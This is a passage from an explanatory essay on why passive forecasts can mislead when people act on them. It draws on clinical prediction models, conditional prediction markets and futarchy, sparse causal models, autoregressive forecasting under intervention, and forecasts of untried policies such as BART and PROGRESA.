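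A model that leaves out treatment gives a valid passive forecast under current care, but it's a poor guide to changing that care. One model, meant to identify low-risk pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home, predicted a low risk of death for those with asthma. They had probably done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, which they would have lost if sent home. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should start statins, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during the ten years of follow-up, so some people score as low risk only because similar people went on to take the drug.

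### Forecasts that make themselves true

Models that lead to harmful decisions often still predict accurately, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy, so it keeps the treatment for those who a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But these are the patients it helps, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

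With made-up numbers, the result looks like this.

| Tumour | Patients | Alive after six months if everyone is treated | Alive after six months under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 50 | 30 |

Twenty more patients die under the new rule. The usual score for such a model is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

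The reverse also happens. Suppose no patients received a heart drug until doctors started giving it to those with a high predicted risk. If the drug works, the high-risk group has fewer heart attacks, so its rate moves closer to the low-risk group's and the AUC falls. The hospital might then withdraw the model even though using it prevents heart attacks.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is no better as a safeguard. In the cancer example, the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and the actual rate falls to 30%, so calibration gets worse. But it would also get worse if survival improved. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have helped anyone, because unchanged rates mean that either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference.

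The proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one, patients fall into two groups, and treatment now depends on a threshold. The radiotherapy story is also hypothetical. In simulations, though, some harmful models had a rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects, and the increase sometimes exceeded 0.1. This is a practical concern because American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer that hospitals randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

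### Markets that bet on a decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price serves as a forecast of its probability. A conditional market refunds all bets unless some other event happens first. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use such markets to choose policies. A company board could likewise run one market on its share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't, and compare the two forecasts.

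The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that a conditional price is a passive forecast. In 2022, a play-money market put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The implied chance without a declaration was 5.4%. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes and escalation. They may also have thought that declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other risks too.

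The second story alone can produce the whole difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leaders are aggressive. Aggressive leaders declare a no-fly zone half of the time, and the chance of a launch under them is 24%. Cautious leaders declare one 5% of the time, and the chance of a launch under them is 3%. Suppose also that the declaration has no effect on the chance of a launch. Then the chance of a launch is 18% given a declaration and 5.4% without one, just as in the market. If someone else made the choice for the leaders, the chance would be 7.2% either way.

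Setting a deadline for the decision and a later date for the outcome rules out reverse causation, such as a falling share price that gets the chief executive fired. It doesn't rule out a common cause of both. For example, a new owner who hates the chief executive might fire them and then wreck the company.

### Whether the market can make the decision itself

In a later post, Dynomight argued that the problem remains even if the price alone determines the decision, so that no hidden motive can influence it. Suppose two coins each have a market on whether they will land heads. The organiser will flip only the coin with the higher price and refund trades on the other. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and thinks there is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The trader thinks A is slightly more likely to land heads,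 but may sensibly pay more for B. If other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will drop and the trader will get a refund, whereas if they find out that it always lands heads, the trader will win.

No payout rule can fix this if a cancelled market refunds its bets. Two traders who disagree only about what would have happened in the cancelled case expect the same return from a contract, so they will pay the same price for it.

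Several commenters defended the markets. So8res argued that the reasoning works only for bids that leave the decision unchanged. A trader who pushes B above A without knowing which kind of coin it is has bought an actual 59% chance of a payout and would do better to sell. Dynomight agreed that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment to bid.

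The defenders have a point about choosing the best option. If somebody will find out before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads, then it is right to keep B in contention, because the organiser can flip B if it does and A if it doesn't. But even So8res granted that the price of an unlikely option isn't a reliable estimate of that option's value. So a board that wants to know how much firing the chief executive would change the share price, and not only whether to do it, has a problem whichever side is right.

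Hanson replied in *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision rests on information not reflected in the prices. He therefore proposed letting the market decide, or letting the decision makers trade in it, and making the moment of decision clear. In the no-fly-zone example, trading by people who knew the leaders' temperament would have moved the price before the declaration, so the declaration would have revealed less. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on the same blog, he added that he and others had long known about the problem, and that prices conditional on random decisions also solve it.

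Dynomight also favors making some decisions at random. A decision-maker can promise to roll a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, the market refunds the bets and the decision-maker decides however they like, with or without the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker tosses a coin to decide. Traders therefore have to forecast what follows a decision made by coin toss, which reveals nothing about anybody's motives. A research funder could do something similar with a hundred proposed trials, by running five chosen at random and using the prices to choose among the other 95.

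A variation needs less randomness because it makes some bets larger. In Dynomight's example, a website owner reads appeals from banned commenters only if the market gives them at least a 25% chance of success. That distorts the prices, because traders who think an appeal is hopeless expect a refund if they're right. So the owner also reads one in ten of the low-priced appeals and makes those bets ten times as large, which is 1/P weighting again, applied to bets.

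Deciding at random can do serious harm when the stakes are high, as when NATO is considering a no-fly zone. Hanson suggested limiting the harm by randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have approved. Skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A reader of Overcoming Bias replied that the bets would also need to be conditional on the random draw. Otherwise, the price for "not adopted" would still mix a few random rejections with all the proposals that the market turned down for good reason.

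The essay *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes a harsher criticism, arguing that randomisation recovers causal estimates only by cutting the link between prices and decisions. Under the die scheme, that is true of the one decision in twenty made by coin toss. Prices can still guide the other nineteen, so the scheme is still somewhat useful, but traders must be willing to do research for a contract that will probably be refunded.

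### When the two forecasts are the same

The two forecasts are the same when chance decides the action, for example if the shop owner tossed a coin each week. Van Geloven and colleagues call randomised trials the only setting where purely predictive methods may give a patient's risk under each treatment. But many trials are small and exclude most ordinary patients. And if people stop taking the drug during the trial, a forecast for patients who keep taking it still needs causal methods.

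The other route is to supply every confounder and use a method that adjusts for all of them. Bai proved that the gap is then zero for the best possible predictor, whatever the shape of the relationships. The choice of method matters even when the confounder is supplied. Supplying the future of Z removed the gap for least squares, but TabPFN-TS kept 89% of it. TiRex-2 relied less on the control when given the extra variable, and its estimate from randomised histories fell from 0.97 to 0.63. In medicine, the variables needed for adjustment may differ from the ones a doctor will have when using the model, so developers have to collect them separately. Confounders are easiest to supply when past actions followed a rule based only on recorded information. Hanson's advice that decision-makers should trade in the market serves the same purpose, because their trades add what they know to the price.

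A user of forecasting software can run Bai's test without knowing the true effect, but only if confounding is stronger in some stretches of the records than in others. Bai found almost no such variation in a public dataset of electricity transformer readings. Least squares estimated the effect of the chosen control at −0.25, and Chronos-2 estimated it at +0.08. The operator could not tell from the records which sign was right and would have to run an experiment.

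## How causal structure reduces the data a forecast needs

Once a forecaster knows that an effect is identified, they still need enough records to estimate it. A causal graph can also reduce the number needed, because each missing arrow is a direct effect the forecaster doesn't have to estimate.

### Counting the numbers

Ten yes/no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of values. A forecaster who assumes nothing about how the variables are related has to estimate the probability of each combination. This takes 1,023 estimates, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others.

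If there are ten yes/no variables and none has more than two direct causes, each mechanism is a small table giving the probability of a "yes" for each combination of the variable's causes. A variable with two causes needs four numbers. In a graph without loops, at least one variable has no cause and needs one number, and another has at most one cause and needs at most two. The other eight need at most four each, so the total is at most 1 + 2 + 32 = 35. With twenty variables, the total is at most 75, compared with 1,048,575 for a full joint distribution with no assumed causal structure.

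The saving comes entirely from arrows missing from the causal graph. If each variable directly influenced every later one, the ten tables would need 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 numbers, for a total of 1,023, as many as the full joint distribution.

Causal structure leaves a forecaster with fewer numbers to estimate, so fewer observations are needed. In *Testing Bayesian Networks*, Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) considered n yes/no variables with at most d direct causes each. To learn the probability of every possible event to within ε, a forecaster needs about 2ᵈ × n / ε² observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of variables, or allowing each variable one more direct cause, therefore roughly doubles the data required. Without causal structure, doubling the number of variables roughly squares the data required.

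The formula is the same whether the forecaster knows the graph or has to find it in the same records. However, the method for an unknown graph takes exponential time, and Canonne and colleagues knew of no fast method that needs as few observations.

A causal model can reduce the data a forecast needs even if some of its arrows point the wrong way. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chain in which X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃. The reversed chain implies the same independences, so it fits the same passive data. Either chain needs five numbers for yes/no variables, instead of seven, so a passive forecaster can use whichever is convenient. Some orders do lose the saving. If X and Y have no connection except that both cause Z, the causal order needs six numbers, but starting from Z takes seven.

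The causal version matters when someone sets a variable, because that replaces only that variable's factor. Each of the ten variables can be left as it is, set to "yes" or set to "no", so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible situations, each with its own probabilities. The 35 numbers of a correct causal model are enough to forecast all of them, while a perfect passive model describes only the situation in which nobody sets anything.

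### Relearning after a change

The same property can reduce the data a forecast needs when a system changes. Suppose the shop always charges its normal price, and a new office block nearby raises the share of busy weeks from 50% to 80%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal direction** | | |
| Share of weeks that are busy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance of selling out in a busy week | 0.70 | 0.70 |
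| Chance of selling out in a slow week | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Reverse direction** | | |
| Chance of selling out | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Chance that a sold-out week was busy | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Chance that any other week was busy | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Both sets of numbers describe the shop perfectly before and after the change. But an owner who reasons from cause to effect has to update only one number, instead of the three needed to reason backwards from sell-outs.

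The difference grows when the variables have more possible values. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) considered a cause A and an effect B with ten possible values each. The causal model has 9 numbers for A and 90 for B given A, while the reverse model has 9 for B and 90 for A given B. If only the distribution of A changes, the causal model has to relearn 9 numbers, but the reverse model may have to relearn all 99. The data needed to fit a model grows roughly in proportion to how many numbers it has to learn, so the researchers argued that the causal model should adapt faster.

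They tested this on 10,000 simulated changes to A. Each model first learned the original system from plentiful data, then updated itself after every new observation from the changed one. The causal model adapted faster, and its lead was greatest in the first 10 to 20 observations. With enough data, the two models became equally good. The causal model is therefore most useful to someone who has only a handful of observations since the change.

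Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the causal model's lead would be smaller if the link from A to B had changed instead. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2021) found that the lead can disappear or reverse. The paper points out that the usual guarantees for this kind of step-by-step learning depend mainly on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to change. When the cause changes, the causal model has the advantage on both measures. If each variable has K possible values, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the reverse model.

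Someone can also set the effect from outside, so that it no longer depends on the cause. When the researchers simulated this case, using variables with 20 values and drawing every probability table uniformly at random, the reverse model started closer to its target and learned faster than the causal model. Counting the numbers to relearn would instead predict a narrow lead for the causal model, which has 90 with ten values, against 99 for the reverse model. The reverse model's lead was smaller than the causal model's lead after changes to the cause, so the causal model still did better on an even mix of the two kinds of change.

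The results also depended on the kind of system. When the researchers drew the tables so that causes and effects looked statistically alike, the causal model was only slightly faster after a change to the cause, and neither model was consistently faster after a change to the effect. The results were similar for normally distributed variables with a linear relationship.

This matters for another idea from Bengio and colleagues, identifying the cause by seeing which model adapts faster. In *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery*, Schwabe, Lange and colleagues (2025) reran the method on pairs of variables with five values each and varied the share of interventions made on the effect. The method found the right direction when all the interventions were on the cause, but its answer changed as more of them were on the effect. Another method, ENCO, kept favouring the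 right direction unless every intervention was on the effect. ENCO doesn't choose between the two directions by comparing how well they fit the data, and when an intervention sets a variable, it ignores how well the model predicts that variable.

ENCO can do that because it uses knowledge of which variable was set, which someone planning an action also has. A shop owner who decides to fix the price doesn't need new data to relearn the pricing mechanism, because the owner's decision replaces it. How quickly a model adapts matters more when someone else has changed the system and the forecaster doesn't know how.

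### Sparse structure and causal direction

With more than two variables, researchers can measure separately how much a forecaster gains by leaving out irrelevant variables and how much by getting the causal directions right. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) simulated systems of 10 and 20 variables and trained neural networks to predict each variable. The networks differed only in their inputs, which were all the other variables, only the direct causes, only the direct effects, or both the direct causes and effects. The researchers then tested the networks on interventions that weren't in the training data.

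When training data were scarce, the networks restricted to direct causes did better than those that used every variable. The gap was larger in systems with more variables and fewer arrows, as expected from the counting argument. But the networks that used both causes and effects had the lowest average error at every sample size. An effect often carries useful information about its cause (a sell-out, for example, is evidence of a busy week), and a model restricted to causes can't use that information.

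The average error hid a serious weakness in the models that used effects as inputs. If someone sets an effect from outside, it stops being evidence about its cause. In the shop, the owner might lock the door and put up a "sold out" sign, and a model that relied on sell-outs would predict a busy week. When Scherrer and colleagues tested models trained on 1,000 observations, all of them had similar average errors. But for the direct causes of the variable that had been set, every model that used effects as inputs was prone to large errors, while the causal models were not.

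When the models were also allowed to adapt to new conditions, those with some structure adapted much faster than those without, but the causal models were only slightly faster than the other structured ones. In these systems, then, sparse structure accounted for most of the reduction in data needed, and the right causal direction mainly protected against a particular kind of failure.

### An experiment with planned actions

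In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) studied a task closer to everyday planning, predicting a system's state a few steps after an action. The experiment used five simulated systems with 10 variables and two with 20. At each step, a variable's new value depended on the previous values of its direct causes, plus noise. In about half the training steps, the simulation set one randomly chosen variable to a random value.

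Because the actions were random, nothing confounded their effects. Any sufficiently flexible model could have learned those effects with enough data, so the experiment measured only how much data each model needed.

The causal model had one small neural network per variable and learned which arrows to keep, with a penalty for each one. The three models it was compared with each used a single network for the whole system: a variational autoencoder, which compresses the system's state into a few hidden numbers, a recurrent network modelled on the Dreamer family of AI systems, and a small Transformer. This table gives the average squared error three steps after an action on one variable, in three of the 10-variable systems.

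| Model | 500 observations | 2,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, arrows learned | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Causal, given the true arrows | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Dreamer-style | 0.076 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Transformer | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

With 2,000 observations, the causal model had found exactly the right arrows in the causal graph and was more accurate than any of its competitors with 10,000. With 500 observations, it hadn't removed a single arrow, so its lead at that size came from treating each variable separately and from using information about what an action does. Giving it the true arrows cut its error with 500 observations from 0.014 to 0.008, but made almost no difference with 2,000.

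Madapathi also tested actions on two variables at once, which never happened in training. The causal model handles these by replacing two mechanisms instead of one. The other models received the action as an ordinary input and had to extrapolate to combined actions. They did much better when Madapathi built knowledge of what an action sets into the planner. The planner then used each model to predict what would happen without any action, overwrote the variables that the action sets, and continued the prediction from there. The errors below are averages over all five 10-variable systems, with 10,000 observations.

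| Model | One variable set | Two variables set | Two variables set, model told what the action sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, arrows learned | 0.009 | 0.008 | Built in |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Dreamer-style | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Transformer | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

Overwriting the variables that an action sets removed most of the disadvantage on double actions for two of the three competitors. A forecaster who knows which variables an action sets can therefore get much of the benefit of a causal graph without having one. This works in Madapathi's systems because an action affects other variables only from the next step on.

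Lower error didn't always lead to better decisions. In a planning test, each model chose among six actions and had to avoid any that would push a certain variable past a safety limit. Madapathi scored violations on a scale where a planner that knows the true system scores 0 and one that assumes actions do nothing scores 1. For single actions in the 10-variable systems, the causal model scored 0.25 and the best competitor 0.31, a difference within the noise. The scores were 0.18 and 0.28 for double actions, and 0.40 and 0.54 in the 20-variable systems.

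Even a causal model with the correct causal graph scored 0.24 on single actions in the smaller systems and 0.34 in the larger ones. A correct graph doesn't remove errors in the fitted mechanisms or in the measurement of the starting point.

### When the variables have to be learned

These gains depended on the model using the right variables. Madapathi also tried a version that constructed its own variables by compressing the observations, and it did worse than the unstructured models. Its error was 0.032 in the 10-variable systems and 0.157 in the 20-variable systems, compared with 0.009 and 0.032 for the version that used the observed variables.

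The problem was that an action on the third observed variable, for example, changed the third invented variable, although nothing in the training made the two correspond. The graph was also wrong. In the 20-variable systems, which have 56 and 66 arrows, an average of 62 arrows were misplaced or missing. More data made the model's decisions worse. In the three systems where Madapathi varied the number of observations, the violation score rose from 0.41 with 500 to 0.59 with 10,000.

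Madapathi's paper replaces an earlier version that reported 36 times fewer safety violations for the causal model than for a Transformer. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding two mistakes. The original model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run, so it wasn't using causal structure. Also, to pass the test, a model only had to learn that setting a variable gives it the chosen value, and the unsafe values were outside the range seen in training. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

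The newer results are more believable, partly because the advantage is much smaller. But they come from only seven systems, two of them large, and the simulated mechanisms are the kind the causal model assumes. Madapathi calls this the most favourable setting for the model.

### Forecasting a series from its own past

An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from its last few values. Economists and businesses often fit one to data recorded without intervention and then interpret its coefficients as causal effects. *Causal Forecasting* (Vankadara, Faller and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a model can forecast accurately when no one intervenes but poorly when someone does, even if nothing hidden influences the series and no variable affects another within the same period.

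In one example, a series changes little from one day to the next, so today's value is close to both yesterday's value and the one from the day before. A model that relies on yesterday's value and a model that relies on the value from the day before therefore make nearly identical forecasts when no one intervenes. If someone sets yesterday's value to something new, their forecasts differ sharply.

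For example, suppose that a series has a variance of 1 and each day's value is 0.99 times the previous day's plus noise with a variance of 0.0199. The forecaster doesn't know that only yesterday's value matters, so the fitted model also includes the value from the day before that. With 100 observations, each estimated coefficient will typically be off by about 0.1, but the two errors will nearly cancel. The estimates might be 0.89 and 0.10, for instance, instead of 0.99 and 0.

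| | True coefficients | Estimated coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on yesterday | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Coefficient on the day before | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average squared error, passive forecast | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |
| Average squared error, yesterday's value set at random | 0.0199 | 0.0399 |

The mistake raises the error on passive records by 1% but doubles the error under intervention, when yesterday's value is drawn at random from the series' usual range. Consecutive values in the passive records typically differ by about 0.14, so it hardly matters which one the model attributes the effect to. Under intervention, they differ by about 1.4, ten times as much.

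A forecaster who knew that the day before has no direct influence could leave it out and estimate a single coefficient. In large samples, this knowledge would reduce the estimation error that matters under intervention to about a hundredth of its size, as much as collecting about a hundred times as much data would. For the passive forecast, it would only halve an estimation error that is already tiny.

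Vankadara and colleagues proved a general limit on this gap for autoregressive models. It depends on κ, the condition number of the matrix of covariances between the values used for prediction. This is the matrix's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and it is high when those values move closely together:

|interventional error − passive error| ≤ (2κ − 1) × (passive error − noise variance)

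The last bracket is the part of the passive error that comes from getting the model wrong. In the example, it is only 0.0002, but κ is 1.99/0.01 = 199, so the limit is 397 × 0.0002, or about 0.08. The actual gap is 0.02. Some systems provably come within a small constant factor of the limit, so no rule based on κ alone can be much tighter. As a series gets closer to never returning to its average, κ can grow without bound, and the gap between the two errors can become arbitrarily large.

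They also derived a guarantee for finite samples, which limits the interventional error to 2κ times the sum of three terms:

- the error on the passive records used for fitting,
- a penalty for how flexible the class of models is,
- an allowance for an unlucky sample, which shrinks as the records get longer.

This guarantee is weak for strongly correlated series. In the example, the first term alone is 398 × 0.02, or about 8, while always predicting the series' average would give an error of only about 1. The guarantee is more useful for explaining what drives the risk. When the researchers fitted models to 10,000 random series of 100 steps each, the interventional error was often several times the passive error, and the largest gaps grew with κ roughly as the theory predicts.

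The researchers then tried three kinds of neural network on real hourly data, including electricity use and road traffic. Nobody knows what would have happened under an intervention in those systems, so they trained two copies of each network, replaced the last value before the forecast, and measured how much the copies' forecasts differed. If two forecasts differ widely, at least one must be wrong. The difference was often much larger than on the original data. For WaveNet, it was about ten times larger when the replacement value came from another series. For the Transformer, it was about the same as on the original data.

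A forecaster can run this check on any model without knowing the true effect. A large disagreement between two copies of the model is good evidence that it can't be trusted to predict the effect of the planned action. Agreement is much weaker evidence that it can, because two copies trained on the same confounded records can make the same mistake.

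## Forecasting actions that have never been tried

In Madapathi's simulations, the double actions were new, but each variable had been set on its own during training. Often, though, nobody has taken the action at all, as when a railway hasn't opened or no family has ever received a subsidy. A forecaster then has to assume that the action resembles something people have already done.

### A railway described by its travel times

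In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use BART, a rail system under construction around San Francisco. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalled that planners' usual models predicted flows between zones of a city and were little help with a new kind of transport. His team instead described each way of getting to work by its attributes, such as cost, minutes on board and minutes on foot. They estimated how much each attribute mattered from commuters' choices among cars, carpools and buses. They could then forecast BART's use from its own costs and times.

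In this model, the multinomial logit, each option gets a score, which is a weighted sum of its attributes and the traveller's circumstances. The chance that someone chooses option i is

P(i) = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all available options

Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, reported weights estimated from 771 commuters before BART opened. A minute of walking lowered an option's score by 0.069, and a minute on a bus by 0.026. Ten extra minutes of walking therefore halved an option's odds against any other.

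The formula makes it easy to add an option, because the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is available. This property can also make the forecasts wrong. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue one. The model forecasts that a third of commuters will choose each option, raising bus travel from 50% to 67%, but in reality the two buses would share the existing bus passengers.

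The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden reported that his team had forecast 6.3% and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, and Train's figures show the extent of the errors.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |
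| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, reaching the station by car or bus | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| BART, reaching the station on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |

The full model forecast almost twice the actual BART share, though it was still closer than the official forecast. Train then removed walking to BART from the options and dropped the four people who had done it from the sample. The forecast BART share became 6.3%, against an actual share of 6.2%, and the other shares also match the ones McFadden published. Train made this change after seeing which option the model had forecast badly, so the famous match is partly due to hindsight.

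Train looked for the cause of the error. Two models without the red bus problem still overestimated public transport use, by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original model, so that problem was at most a small part of the explanation. A more important cause was the team's assumption that, apart from measured times and costs, walking to BART was as attractive as walking to a bus. When Train refitted the model to choices made after BART opened, walking to BART was significantly less attractive. The team's walking times to buses were probably also too short, because they came from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines not yet built.

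### A school subsidy that no family had received

In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school. School was already free, so earlier records couldn't show how families responded to a lower price. But they did show how families responded to the wages a child could earn, which the family gives up when the child attends school.

Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, explained how to use those wages. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos, and its child could earn 300. With a subsidy of 100 for attending school, the family has 1,300 pesos if the child works and 1,100 if the child goes to school. An unsubsidised family with an income of 1,100 and a child who could earn 200 faces the same choice between 1,300 and 1,100. The forecaster can therefore use what families like the second one do to predict what the first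 would do with the subsidy, without assuming any particular formula for their preferences.

This works only if a peso of subsidy influences parents in the same way as a peso of wages, and if families facing different wages have similar preferences on average. If the subsidy is large, some children will have no match. A child who could earn 80 pesos, for example, would have to be matched to one who could earn −20.

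PROGRESA was also a randomised experiment, with 320 villages in the programme and 186 as controls, so researchers could check a forecast against the real effect. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, built a more elaborate model in which parents look ahead and decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted it only to data from families who weren't receiving the subsidy, which meant the control villages and the programme villages before payments began.

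For girls aged 12 to 15, the model forecast that the subsidy would raise attendance by 10.1 percentage points, based on the circumstances of families in the programme villages just before the programme began. The measured increase in the experiment was 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the comparison. The forecast for boys was about as large, but their measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically distinguishable from zero.

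The forecast attendance rates look more accurate than the forecast effects. For both sexes, the forecast rate under the subsidy was within one percentage point of the actual rate, which was about 75%. But most of these children would have gone to school without the subsidy, so the rate was much easier to forecast than the effect. The model did worse for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7 points for girls and 8 for boys, although the experimental estimates for this small group were imprecise.

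Todd and Wolpin then forecast the effects of subsidies the government had not tried. The original schedule, if available throughout a marriage, would add 0.54 years of schooling per child. Paying only from sixth grade upwards, with payments 43% higher to keep the total cost the same, would raise that gain by about 25%. Giving families 5,000 pesos a year with no attendance requirement would produce about a fifth of the original schedule's gain at roughly ten times the cost.

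The experiment tested one schedule, and forecasts for other schedules are less certain the more those schedules differ from it. One alternative was a bonus of 30,000 pesos when a child finishes ninth grade. The model assumes that families can't save or borrow, which could matter a great deal for a single large payment. Todd and Wolpin thought this assumption mattered little, because they estimated that families valued an extra peso almost equally whether they were rich or poor at the time.

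### Combining actions that people have tried separately

When people have tried two actions only one at a time, the simplest forecast for doing both adds the two effects:

outcome with both = outcome with A + outcome with B − outcome with neither

For example, a bakery is equally likely to have a busy day or a quiet one, and it sells out on 70% of busy days and 20% of quiet ones. Handing out leaflets makes 80% of days busy. A discount raises the chance of selling out on a busy day to 90% but doesn't change it on a quiet day. The bakery has tried each action long enough to know these results, but has never tried both together.

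| | Busy, sells out | Busy, doesn't | Quiet, sells out | Quiet, doesn't | Sells out, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35% | 15% | 10% | 40% | 45% |
| Discount | 45% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| Leaflets | 56% | 24% | 4% | 16% | 60% |
| Both (forecast) | 72% | 8% | 4% | 16% | 76% |

The discount adds 10 points and the leaflets add 15, so the additive forecast for both is 70%. The correct answer is 76%, because leaflets create more of the busy days on which the discount works. The last row of the table gets this right by multiplying the discount row by the leaflet row and dividing by the "neither" row, one column at a time. In the first column, for instance, 45% × 56% / 35% = 72%. (In general, the results then need rescaling so that they add up to 100%.)

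The method works because each action changes a different mechanism. Leaflets affect how many people come, and the discount affects what happens once they arrive. The method also needs a record of which days were busy. If the bakery wrote down only whether it sold out, the same calculation would give 69%.

Now suppose the leaflets advertise the discount when there is one, so that doing both makes 95% of days busy. The bakery would then sell out on 86.5% of days. Both forecasts would be wrong, but the owner could discover the interaction only by trying the two actions together, because the records of the separate trials would be the same as before.

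Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, worked out in general which untried combinations a forecaster can identify. They write the probability of each result as proportional to a product of factors, each involving some of the measured variables and some of the actions. A forecaster has to state which actions share a factor. There is no need to know the direction of the arrows or to rule out hidden variables and feedback. Two conditions are then enough, provided the groups of actions that share factors don't form a closed loop:

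- For each factor, the records cover every combination of its actions, with all other actions left at their usual setting.
- Every result that is possible under one of the combinations is possible under all of them.

The first condition can save a lot of trials. If ten yes-or-no actions all have separate factors, 11 trials are enough to forecast all 1,024 combinations: one with no action and one for each action alone. In a case with three actions, suppose A interacts with B and B interacts with C, but A and C share no factor. A forecaster who has tried A with B, B with C, and B alone can forecast all three together:

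P(A, B and C) ∝ P(A and B) × P(B and C) / P(B)

If A and C also interact, the three pairs form a loop, but Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues give an algebraic test that covers this case. Trials of the other seven combinations are then enough to forecast the eighth. If a single factor involves all three actions, no set of other trials is enough.

The second condition keeps the denominator from being zero, as it would be if the bakery had never sold out on a quiet day before it tried the discount.

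The researchers tested the method on two biological systems. For a network of signalling molecules, they trained on the baseline and four single actions, then forecast the other 11 combinations. For a simulated gene network in the bacterium *E. coli*, they trained on the baseline and ten single actions, then forecast all 45 pairs. They had no experimental data on the combinations, so they fitted simulators to the available data and treated the simulated results as the truth.

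The factor models generally forecast well, and the errors of one stayed stable in the gene network even when the simulator followed a causal graph instead of factors. A causal model given the correct graph did best when the simulator followed that graph, but lost much of its accuracy in the gene network when the simulator allowed other patterns. XGBoost, a general-purpose method that was given no information about the structure, did surprisingly well on the gene network, where its results were almost identical to those of a linear regression. Structure was more useful for the signalling molecules, where the effects of the actions were further from additive.

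### Combining actions in a sequence

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues left sequences of actions for future work, but a similar argument applies if each step has its own mechanism. Suppose doctors have given some sick patients drug A for two months and others drug B for two months, but nobody has received A and then B.

| Drug this month | Chance a sick patient is well next month | Chance a well patient stays well |
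|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 95% |

After two months, 48% of patients on A are well, compared with 35% of patients on B. To forecast A followed by B, the forecaster combines the first-month results of the patients on A with the second-month results of the patients on B. The forecast is that 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65% of patients will be well, more than under either plan that doctors have tried.

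The general g-formula couldn't produce this forecast, because it would need records of patients who took B after A. The shortcut assumes that the first drug affects the final result only through whether the patient is well or sick after a month. This assumption fails if patients who recover on A are more fragile than those who recover on B. That is quite likely here, because only a fifth of patients recover on B and they may be the healthiest. Recording more about each patient makes the assumption more plausible, but leaves fewer records for each kind of patient.

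### Learning from hundreds of gene experiments

With records of enough different actions, a forecaster can try to learn how the features of an action determine its effect. Biologists have some of the best data for this because they can turn individual genes in a cell up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many pairs of genes to test them all, so good forecasts would be useful.

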